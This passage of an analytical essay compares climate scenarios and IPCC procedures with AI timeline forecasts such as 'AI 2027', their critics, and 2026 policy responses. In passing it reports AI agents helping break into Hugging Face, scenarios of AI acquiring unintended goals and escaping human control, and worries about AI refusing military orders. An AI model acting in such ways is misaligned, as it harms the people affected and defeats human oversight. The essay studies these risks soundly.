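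Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the High scenario is not business as usual and that the Medium scenario is not the most likely outcome. They decline to give probabilities, because estimating them takes judgments that scientists don't widely share. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its chance of happening is not negligible, and they accept that this standard is subjective. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that nobody formally assessed how plausible the highest scenario was.

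Such an assessment is possible, though contestable. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* uses probabilistic projections of emissions and finds a chance well below 1 per cent that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5. The 95th percentile of the projections is about 73 billion tonnes a year, which is 53 billion below SSP5-8.5. The new "as high as plausible" scenario, High, reaches only 55 billion, so on those projections the chance of exceeding it in 2100 is more than 5 per cent. Cheaper clean energy may have reduced that chance since the projections were made, but a planner who treats High as a ceiling is taking a risk that the scenario's designers did not quantify.

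Misreading RCP8.5 as a prediction also did political damage. In May 2026 Donald Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. The IPCC had not developed the scenario or made any such admission, but the accusation was easier to believe because so many papers had presented RCP8.5 as the expected future.

Reading RCP8.5 as a prediction also exaggerates progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster put warming by 2100 at about 3.5 °C in the average no-policy scenario and 2.8 °C in an early version of the Medium scenario. Policy and technology have therefore cut expected warming by roughly 0.7 °C, but someone who starts from RCP8.5 would credit them with 1.7 °C.

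### How AI 2027 was presented

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, tells one story month by month, with numerical forecasts in supplements. In the story, the stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model in February 2027.

*AI 2027* calls its scenario the authors' "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. In a box where the story reaches the end of 2026, it warns that the forecast is much less grounded from then on. During 2027 in the story, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. In the same box, *AI 2027* describes that pace as roughly the authors' median guess and adds that the real pace could be up to about five times slower or faster.

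Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

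A forecast's most likely year and its median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the milestone has only a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of that year, and the median is in 2029.

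Few readers work through such distinctions when the title contains a year. *The New York Times* headlined its article "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead", and Semafor still called the scenario a "gloomy prediction" in July 2026. That month, Alexander himself wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group's next scenario "isn't another prediction".

Calling *AI 2027* a prediction is a smaller mistake than calling RCP8.5 business as usual. *AI 2027* presented a best guess, which its authors later graded against events, whereas RCP8.5's designers never thought it was the most likely course. The main mistake readers of *AI 2027* made was assuming that its authors were confident about the date.

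### Headlines about a moving date

That assumption shaped the coverage in January 2026, after the group released its new model. *Inc* reported that an expert who had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had pushed back the timeline for the "possible destruction of humanity", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal exactly how long humanity had left.

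On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a clarification that listed three kinds of error:

- **Confidence.** Some articles implied that the authors had been sure a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- **Mismatched statistics.** Several compared the old most likely year with the new model's output, or with Kokotajlo's new median.
- **The wrong forecaster.** Several attributed to Kokotajlo the date that the model's website displayed by default, which came from Lifland's settings.

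Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later. Measuring the delay from 2027 instead of from his old median makes it look a year longer. The group accepted part of the blame for such comparisons because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the website's default.

### Forecasts at full speed

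The group's forecasts were also ambiguous about non-technical delays, such as government limits on AI, in a way that journalists could not have resolved. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August 2026 the group decided that its dates would apply only if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

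A forecast that assumes AI development continues at full speed is close to a projection. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 on that assumption, and there is a 25 per cent chance that governments slow AI enough to prevent that. The overall chance of arrival by then is 0.75 × 60, or 45 per cent. If governments do intervene and 2028 passes without the milestone, that does not count against the full-speed forecast, just as government restrictions on CFCs do not count against Hansen's model.

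The conversion is partial, since the forecasters still predict investment, chip supply and algorithmic progress inside the model. The condition is also hard to check, because nobody measures how far AI development falls short of the fastest feasible pace, whereas scientists measure carbon dioxide every year. The United States already restricts chip exports, and a local authority that refuses a data centre might delay a training run. Unless the group lists in advance which events like these count as a slowdown, it could excuse almost any late milestone.

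A full-speed date is also the closest thing in AI forecasting to a no-policy scenario. If people quote it without saying that it assumes full-speed development, it will become the new "business as usual", even though the group publishes it partly to persuade governments to intervene.

### AI 2040: a plan written as a story

The AI Futures Project described its proposed intervention in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. The proposals include slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

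The closest climate equivalent to *AI 2040* is the Very Low scenario, which modellers design to meet a temperature goal and then check against how fast countries could plausibly change. *AI 2040* needs a similar check on its politics, since it describes its plan as only "plausible enough to aim for". A commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would accept the link between AI and rivalry with China by 2028, as the story requires, and asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies. A single story can't easily answer such questions, because each answer would change what happens next.

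### How detail lowers the odds

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but lowers the chance that all of it comes true. The table shows the arithmetic for a story like *AI 2027*. The first four percentages in the middle column are invented. The last is the midpoint of an estimate that Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He put the chance of the story's AI acquiring its particular goals at "maybe 10% or 20%", and added that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

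| Event added to the story | Chance, given the events above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research during 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| China has merged its leading AI projects by then | 40% | 12% |
| Chinese spies steal the leading American model | 40% | 4.8% |
| The leading company's AI acquires goals that its makers did not intend | 50% | 2.4% |
| Those goals are the particular ones in the story | 15% | 0.36% |

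The complete story has about one chance in 280, although no single step looks far-fetched. People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break alone. Both answers can't be right, because the chance of a break alone already includes the cases where an invasion also happens.

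The warning still deserves attention, because the danger can be much more likely than the whole story. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AI takes over the research in 2027, and then a 50 per cent chance that it acquires unintended goals whatever China does, the chance of both is 15 per cent, about 40 times the chance of the full story. The theft, the merger and the exact goals are only one route to that outcome. To show that the danger is small, critics have to dispute the 30 or the 50 per cent.

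Climate scientists can separate a scenario's storyline from its outcome more easily than AI forecasters can. Van Vuuren and colleagues call their storylines illustrative because many different economies could produce the same emissions, and a climate model would project much the same warming for all of them. AI forecasters have no single quantity that summarises a scenario as well as emissions do. Two worlds with equal computing power could differ in who controls the AI and whether it does what its makers want.

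### A set of AI futures

Another approach is to write several deliberately different stories. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published such a set in 2025 as *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. The think tank borrowed its first step, listing the main drivers of change, partly from the storylines behind the climate scenarios and from the oil company Shell.

The centre began with 25 drivers and kept nine that it judged important for decisions and reasonably independent of one another. They include whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, whether one developer leads by a year or more, and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding agreement. The centre treated each driver as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The staff then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Excluding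 an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, for example, removes 128 of the 512 by itself. They grouped the remaining worlds into about ten stories and revised the stories with comments from 20 experts.

The centre considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it, so that policymakers would think about each one in turn. The number of scenarios that contain an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The centre left out scenarios in which powerful AI that anyone can download causes no large-scale harm. It said it did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because such scenarios are unlikely. If most of the remaining scenarios contain a disaster, that is partly because of this choice.

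The set also has no equivalent of a climate model, which calculates warming independently of the storyline. The centre estimated AI progress in each scenario mainly from its story, so the graphs illustrate the stories but don't test them. The experts it consulted included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the set is less independent of *AI 2027* than its variety suggests.

Readers can still compare the scenarios with events. The centre's fastest scenario had AI scoring 1.21 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, while its slower ones had the score rising from 0.75 by only 0.05 to 0.1 a year. The best score in AI Digest's survey results was 1.13. But several scenarios share their opening years, so readers can't tell from an early match which ending will follow. Similarly, RCP8.5's match with emissions up to 2020 could not establish whether its coal use in 2100 was right.

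### One story or several

Anyone who writes a single story has to make its parts fit together. If they write that a government takes control of a company, they have to say what the company's rivals do next, and a critic can then object to that step. Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. It also attracted readers, including Vice President JD Vance, who might never have seen a table of parameters.

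A set of scenarios is better than a single one for testing a decision. A law that works only if one company is far ahead will look good in a scenario with a clear leader and poor in one where several companies are level. But a set without probabilities can't show whether a precaution is worth its price. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in the worst scenario, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when that scenario is more than 2 per cent likely. Without an estimate of that probability, an official has to guess, and may treat all the scenarios as equally likely or assume that the middle one is the forecast.

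RCP8.5's designers gave no probability for it, but that did not prevent its misuse, because other researchers supplied one. Publishing a precise probability for a whole scenario would not help much either, since the number would be tiny and would depend on details that hardly matter. Forecasters could instead estimate rough probability ranges for the few events that most of their scenarios share, such as AI taking over AI research by a given year, and print them beside each scenario's title.

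## Critics of climate models and critics of AI models

People who reject climate projections and people who reject AI forecasts often accuse modellers of choosing numbers that give the answer they want, and warn governments against acting on the results. Such a complaint is stronger when the model has passed few tests and when the critic points to something that other people can check.

### Tuned models, hot models and uncertainty

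People who dispute the main findings of climate science often argue that modellers simply tune their models to match past warming. Most modelling groups don't tune to the warming trend, and nobody can tune a model to temperatures that haven't happened yet. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the old projections they checked were consistent with later observations once they accounted for the actual forcing. Tuning is a stronger concern for hindcasts, where modellers already know the temperatures.

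Critics also commonly argue that climate models "run hot". In *Global Warming*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the meteorologist Roy Spencer (2024) writes that the world has warmed more slowly over the past 50 years than almost all climate models simulate, and that the models do not even conserve energy. Both points are partly true. Many models conserve energy only approximately, though this reveals little about their climate sensitivity. Some of the latest models did simulate too much warming, but climate scientists identified them and the IPCC gave them less weight in its temperature projections. Those adjusted projections, which are the ones governments see, have stayed close to observed temperatures so far.

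Greater uncertainty about warming strengthens the case for precaution, even if the central estimate stays the same. In an invented example where damage rises with the square of warming, a certain 3 °C causes 9 units of damage, while equal chances of 2 and 4 °C cause 10 units on average. Contrarians argue instead that governments should wait until the science is more certain, which would make sense if outcomes could only turn out better than expected.

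### The Department of Energy's 2025 report

A report published by the US Department of Energy on 29 July 2025 combined all three themes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited its five authors, including Spencer, and they wrote it in four months. They claimed that climate models "offer little guidance" on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and that overly sensitive models and extreme emissions scenarios together exaggerate future warming. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the report to support its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare.

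More than 85 scientists responded within the 30-day comment period with a review of over 400 pages. Dessler and Kopp (2025) summarise it in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. For Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, Tandon, Hickman and colleagues (2025) also asked specialists to check individual claims, including some that cited the specialists' own work. The table gives three of the Climate Working Group's claims about projections.

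| Working group's claim | Scientists' reply |
|---|---|
| Models warm the US Corn Belt far too fast | The Corn Belt covers less than 1% of the planet, and changes in land use there have helped to offset warming. Across the Northern Hemisphere, models are as likely to warm too little as too much |
| Sea level is rising more slowly than the IPCC projected for 2050 | The projected rise speeds up over time, so less than half of it should have happened by the halfway point |
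| The stratosphere has warmed since 2000, contrary to the models | Models also show the lower stratosphere recovering, because the ozone layer is recovering |

The claim about sea level is easy to check. By 2025 the sea had risen 7.4 centimetres above its 1995–2014 average. At the recent rate of about 0.46 centimetres a year, it will have risen 9.7 centimetres by 2030, within the 9 to 10 centimetres the IPCC projected.

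The group's criticism was stronger on the tropical Pacific, where the temperature difference between west and east has grown although models predict that it will shrink. Richard Seager, whose work the group cited, agrees that the models get this wrong. The group took the error as a sign that climate sensitivity might be low, but Seager says nobody knows what it implies for sensitivity. The group also wrote that the IPCC had not relied on climate model simulations to estimate sensitivity in 2021. That is an overstatement, but if it were true, faulty simulations would be no reason to doubt the IPCC's estimate.

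According to Dessler and Kopp, the group discussed the record heat of 2023 in one part of its report but ignored it in the part on sensitivity. One possible cause of that heat is a strong amplifying feedback from clouds, which would mean a higher sensitivity. They also found that nearly 11 per cent of the report's citations were to its authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4 per cent in the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science. They object that, in dealing with uncertainty, the group considered mainly outcomes that are better than most analysts expect. They write that the same reasoning would lead people not to buy insurance.

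Two of the group's members welcomed the response, at least in principle. Steven Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that it looked like exactly the kind of discussion he had hoped for. However, Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, complained of "whining and posturing" from climate scientists and very little serious criticism.

That September the National Academies (2025), which advise the US government on science, published their own review of the evidence since 2009. They concluded that the harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is beyond scientific dispute. They also noted that every climate model, whatever its sensitivity, projects further warming if greenhouse gases keep rising, and that basic physics gives the same result. The dispute over which models overestimate warming is therefore about how much warming to expect.

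In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the Climate Working Group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The EPA still repealed the endangerment finding in February, but it dropped the group's report and stated that it would not rely on the group's work for any part of the rule. It based the repeal on its reading of the law instead, according to E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback*. Opponents sued. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to the contrarian blog Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

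### Probabilities that nobody can score

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case against using AI forecasts in policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concerns estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, and the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution tells us little about whether people could lose control of AI.
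- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and how governments will respond to it.
- **Track record.** A forecaster who can't explain a number might still deserve trust after many good forecasts, but ordinary forecasts say almost nothing about skill with very rare events.

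They support the last point with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 per cent, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. F is clearly better, but each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic scoring rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

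The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, and luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both predicted the same events, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. That is still far too many to collect in practice, since the 2022 forecasting tournament had only 38 resolved questions by 2025.

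Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to report the high end of a range. But a high number can also reflect honest uncertainty. Someone who thinks 1 per cent and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure should give a probability of about 0.5 per cent, whatever the scoring rule.

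Their argument also applies to low estimates of extinction risk. If no method can justify the AI experts' median estimate in the 2022 tournament, none can justify the superforecasters' much lower one, and an official who treats the risk as negligible is relying on an equally unsupported estimate. The superforecasters in that tournament also underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. This is a reason not to assume that forecasting errors always overstate the risk, although it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

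Climate projections do much better on the same criteria. They also lack a close reference class, because no earlier civilisation has doubled the carbon dioxide in the air, but they are supported by physical theory, evidence from ancient climates and several decades of checked projections.

### Limits on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population, now a little over eight billion, and implied that it would become infinite in 2026.

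He argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that ideas usually get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping computer chips improving at the same rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

The chip example is less damaging to takeoff models than it looks. In those 43 years, chip performance doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of performance, far above the one-for-one return needed for a feedback loop to accelerate. Ideas became much harder to find, but the returns would still have been high enough if better chips had automatically supplied more research. In fact, the improvement came mostly from people and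 new factories. Most takeoff models already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their forecasts depend on how strong this effect is in AI research, and Thorstad's two examples differ enormously in its strength.

His demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to meet. It applies most strongly to claims about machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, and less strongly to the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which requires a much smaller lead over the best people.

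### Marcus on AI 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he objects that the story moves from one AI system to the next without explaining how anyone builds them. For instance, developers can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics and check the answers automatically, but they can't do that for the effects of a tariff or a war. Marcus also thinks frightening stories help AI companies raise money, and so speed up the race that the forecasters want to slow.

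The best-known part of the critique is Marcus's calculation of the scenario's probability. If the scenario needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. Marcus chose the 5 per cent for illustration and assumed independence for simplicity, but the independence assumption produces most of the result.

Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance of very fast AI progress, that each of the eight developments has an even chance if it occurs, and that none of them happens otherwise. Each development still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all eight is 0.1 × 0.5⁸, or one in 2,560, which is ten million times as high as if they were independent. The steps in *AI 2027* are linked in roughly this way, since an AI that is good at research makes the next AI more likely, but the full story remains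 improbable.

### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project has responded at length to a different essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, in which they argue that AI will spread slowly, like other technologies. They point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could test each improvement on real roads. They expect similar limits wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

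AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that self-driving cars improved slowly because AI learned so little from each hour on the road, and that future AI may learn more. It also argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it.

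The teenager's example shows that it is possible to learn without decades of practice, but not when AI will learn as efficiently. The group reasonably treats this efficiency as another parameter in its models, but critics can fairly ask where the value comes from.

### Four tests for a critic

Critics of climate models and critics of AI models use similar language, so asking the same questions of both is useful. Does the critic name an error that others can check? Would contrary results change the critic's mind? Is there a tested alternative? Has the criticized result already survived serious tests?

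| | Energy Department's working group | Narayanan and Kapoor | Thorstad | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable error | Many claims, several of them wrong | Yes, scores can't detect inflated tail risks | Partly, mostly a lack of evidence | Yes, missing steps and an unlikely date |
| Contrary results | Left recent heat out of its case on sensitivity | Hard to see what would count | Asks for strong evidence but sets no threshold | Partly, with a doubt that could be checked by the end of 2025 |
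| Tested alternative | Low sensitivity, which fits the combined evidence poorly | None for the probabilities | Growth that levels off, common in other fields | Years of unreliable AI agents |
| Target | Well-tested projections | Untested probabilities | Untested growth | An untested scenario |

titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model does better than any of these on the first test, because it found faults in the code that the forecasters then corrected and paid for.

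Critics of climate models need an alternative explanation much more than critics of AI forecasts do. Anyone who rejects the standard account of warming has to explain the temperature record, the ice ages and the satellite data some other way. AI critics have no comparable body of successful results to explain, and forecasters have no tested model of takeoff, so a critic can reasonably reject a date for superintelligence without having a better one. Critics of AI forecasts also often want more action on AI. Marcus wants the United States to regulate it and proposes an international research effort on safety. By contrast, John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, told Michigan Public (2025) that arguments like the Energy Department's are always about delay.

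Marcus does follow a contrarian pattern in how he treats uncertainty. He lists ways in which a step could arrive late and concludes that *AI 2027* almost certainly underestimates the time left "by years if not decades". He cites driverless cars and other broken promises, but not the many forecasts that AI has beaten. A long list of uncertain steps is a good reason to widen a forecast, but moving the whole forecast later by decades requires evidence that most of the errors make it too early.

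### What 2026 has overtaken

Marcus doubted *AI 2027*'s prediction that AI agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and was largely right. It was the scenario's least accurate prediction. But Marcus also thought such agents would probably remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years, and that has not held up. By October 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and in *TasteVal* the best model chose experiments more efficiently than the recruited experts. The "rough patch" Marcus saw in pretraining has also ended, at least at OpenAI, where training losses began to fall much faster in 2026.

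Thorstad's argument has been weakened less. AI progress has accelerated, so forecasting some acceleration no longer requires extraordinary evidence. But his argument was about growth that continues through several orders of magnitude, and a doubling of pace at one company is far short of that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

Faster progress has weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism even less. It makes early dates for very capable AI more plausible, and newer timeline models rely less on the comparisons with the brain that their essay criticises. But a forecaster who predicted all of this correctly would still have no record of estimating the chance that such an AI escapes human control.

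## How the models reach policy

Climate projections reach governments through a procedure that governments set up when they founded the IPCC in 1988. AI forecasts have no regular route, so officials come across them in newspapers, podcasts and hearings, usually before any independent body has checked them.

### From a model run to an approved sentence

Climate modelling groups publish their results, and the IPCC's authors assess the literature. The IPCC runs no climate models itself. For its 2021 assessment of the physical science, the authors could use a paper only if a journal had accepted it by 31 January of that year.

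Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and a group of scientists elected by governments selects them. The 2021 assessment had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 publications. Experts reviewed the first draft, and then experts and governments reviewed the second, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors received 78,007 comments and had to respond to each one.

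They also had to express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The "low confidence" label on the IPCC's higher sea-level projection comes from this scale.

Finally, government delegates spent two weeks going through the summary line by line, and every sentence needed consensus. The authors could reject any wording that the underlying chapters didn't support, so a government could get a sentence softened or removed but could not insert a finding of its own. A government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute later.

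### A court ruling and a flood barrier

Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, by about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on future emissions, called a carbon budget. The 2021 assessment put the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or about 12 years of emissions at the rate at that time.

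In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on a carbon budget when it ruled the country's climate law partly unconstitutional. The government's environmental advisers had estimated from IPCC figures and Germany's share of the world's population that the country could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2. The law would have let Germany use up most of that by 2030, leaving drastic cuts for later. The judges accepted that the figure was quite uncertain but held that legislators had to take it into account. Parliament then moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

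London's flood planners need less precision from climate models. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan allows for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise this century but keeps options open for up to 2.7 metres. The agency expects to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, so that the new defence can be working by 2070. Meanwhile, it monitors sea level and other indicators and can bring the dates forward if the water rises faster than expected.

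### What the procedure costs

The IPCC's latest full assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. At two meetings in 2025, governments failed to agree on when to finish the next one.

The procedure also favours caution. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, leaving out any future acceleration in ice flow because the literature contained no agreed way to estimate it. The summary mentioned the omission, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres as an upper limit. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Oreskes and others, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Governments can also remove politically awkward material during approval. In 2014 they deleted graphs of emissions by countries' income group from a summary, although the full report kept them.

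The IPCC's publication delays would be too long for AI forecasters. Its August 2021 report came out about six months after the deadline for papers. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six months.

### Who has read, cited or acted on AI forecasts

The only evidence that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* is his remark to Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The guest was Kokotajlo. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario, while Marcus writes that he "claims to have read" it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He did not rule out a pause, but no public evidence shows that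 the scenario changed any decision.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that month that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She said that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, people had expected this around 2050. She cited no model. Asked later for its evidence, the Commission pointed partly to statements by the heads of AI companies. Dozens of scientists urged von der Leyen to retract the claim. She was arguing for a more flexible seven-year budget because nobody could tell where technology would be by the end of it, and a forecast of "some time between 2026 and 2050" would have supported that argument just as well.

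In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, and called this a personal guess (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By the end of November, everyone in his group expected roughly that milestone during 2027, so a senator who had drafted a deadline around the September figure would already have needed to change it.

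*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators mostly discussed an event that had already happened. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators asked who should pay for such damage and whether stricter rules would let China get ahead. Liu quotes none of them citing a date or a timeline model.

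Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research told U.S. senators that AI companies could have fully automated researchers within two years. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) relied on measurements instead of a timeline model. On one task, Anthropic's Claude sped up the code that trains a small AI model 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

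Two weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra was due to speak at a private briefing for senators. Cotra wrote the best-known timeline model of 2020, but The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes her as an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in.

Officials have read and heard timeline work, and have occasionally repeated a date from it. None of these cases shows a government choosing a policy because of a model's output, whereas the German court relied on the carbon budget in its ruling.

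### What the 2026 measures rest on

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent break-ins by AI agents and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if it became unsafe, but it cites no forecast. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines banned AI by its abilities, such as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Advanced development would also stop until a new regulator had written safety rules.

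The bill still depends on a theory about takeoff. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first characteristic listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This is the feedback loop in the takeoff models, but the bill gives no estimate of its strength. Reason objects that the sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, so the bill would ban systems now in use. Courts would also have to decide what "greatly" means and whether the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic would qualify.

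That estimate may have had more political effect than any timeline model. A day after METR published it, Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and later called a narrow bill on the subject a priority for the next Congress. The timing suggests a connection, but Reason gives no evidence that the estimate prompted the post.

Other proposals rest on more general concerns. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in March, opens its findings with warnings from experts and industry leaders. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links bills in the United States and Britain to fears of AI escaping human control. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable where members worried about sensitive government data, fake pornography and AI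 that might refuse military orders. Irwin (2026) observed in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that these concerns had not produced much law by September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his sources as the government's AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies, and mentions no timeline model. The institute had sent Burnham a letter the day before, and he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute wrote that AI was already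 accelerating AI development, that how far this would go was "highly uncertain", and that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The policy statement came one day after the letter, which is admirably fast, but some of the caution was lost. The institute twice called its judgments highly uncertain. In the government's press release, Burnham said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Under the IPCC's procedure, the scientists would have been present to object, and a term with a defined meaning would have had to replace "highly uncertain".

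### Two attempts at an IPCC for AI

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts worked on each edition, and the AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

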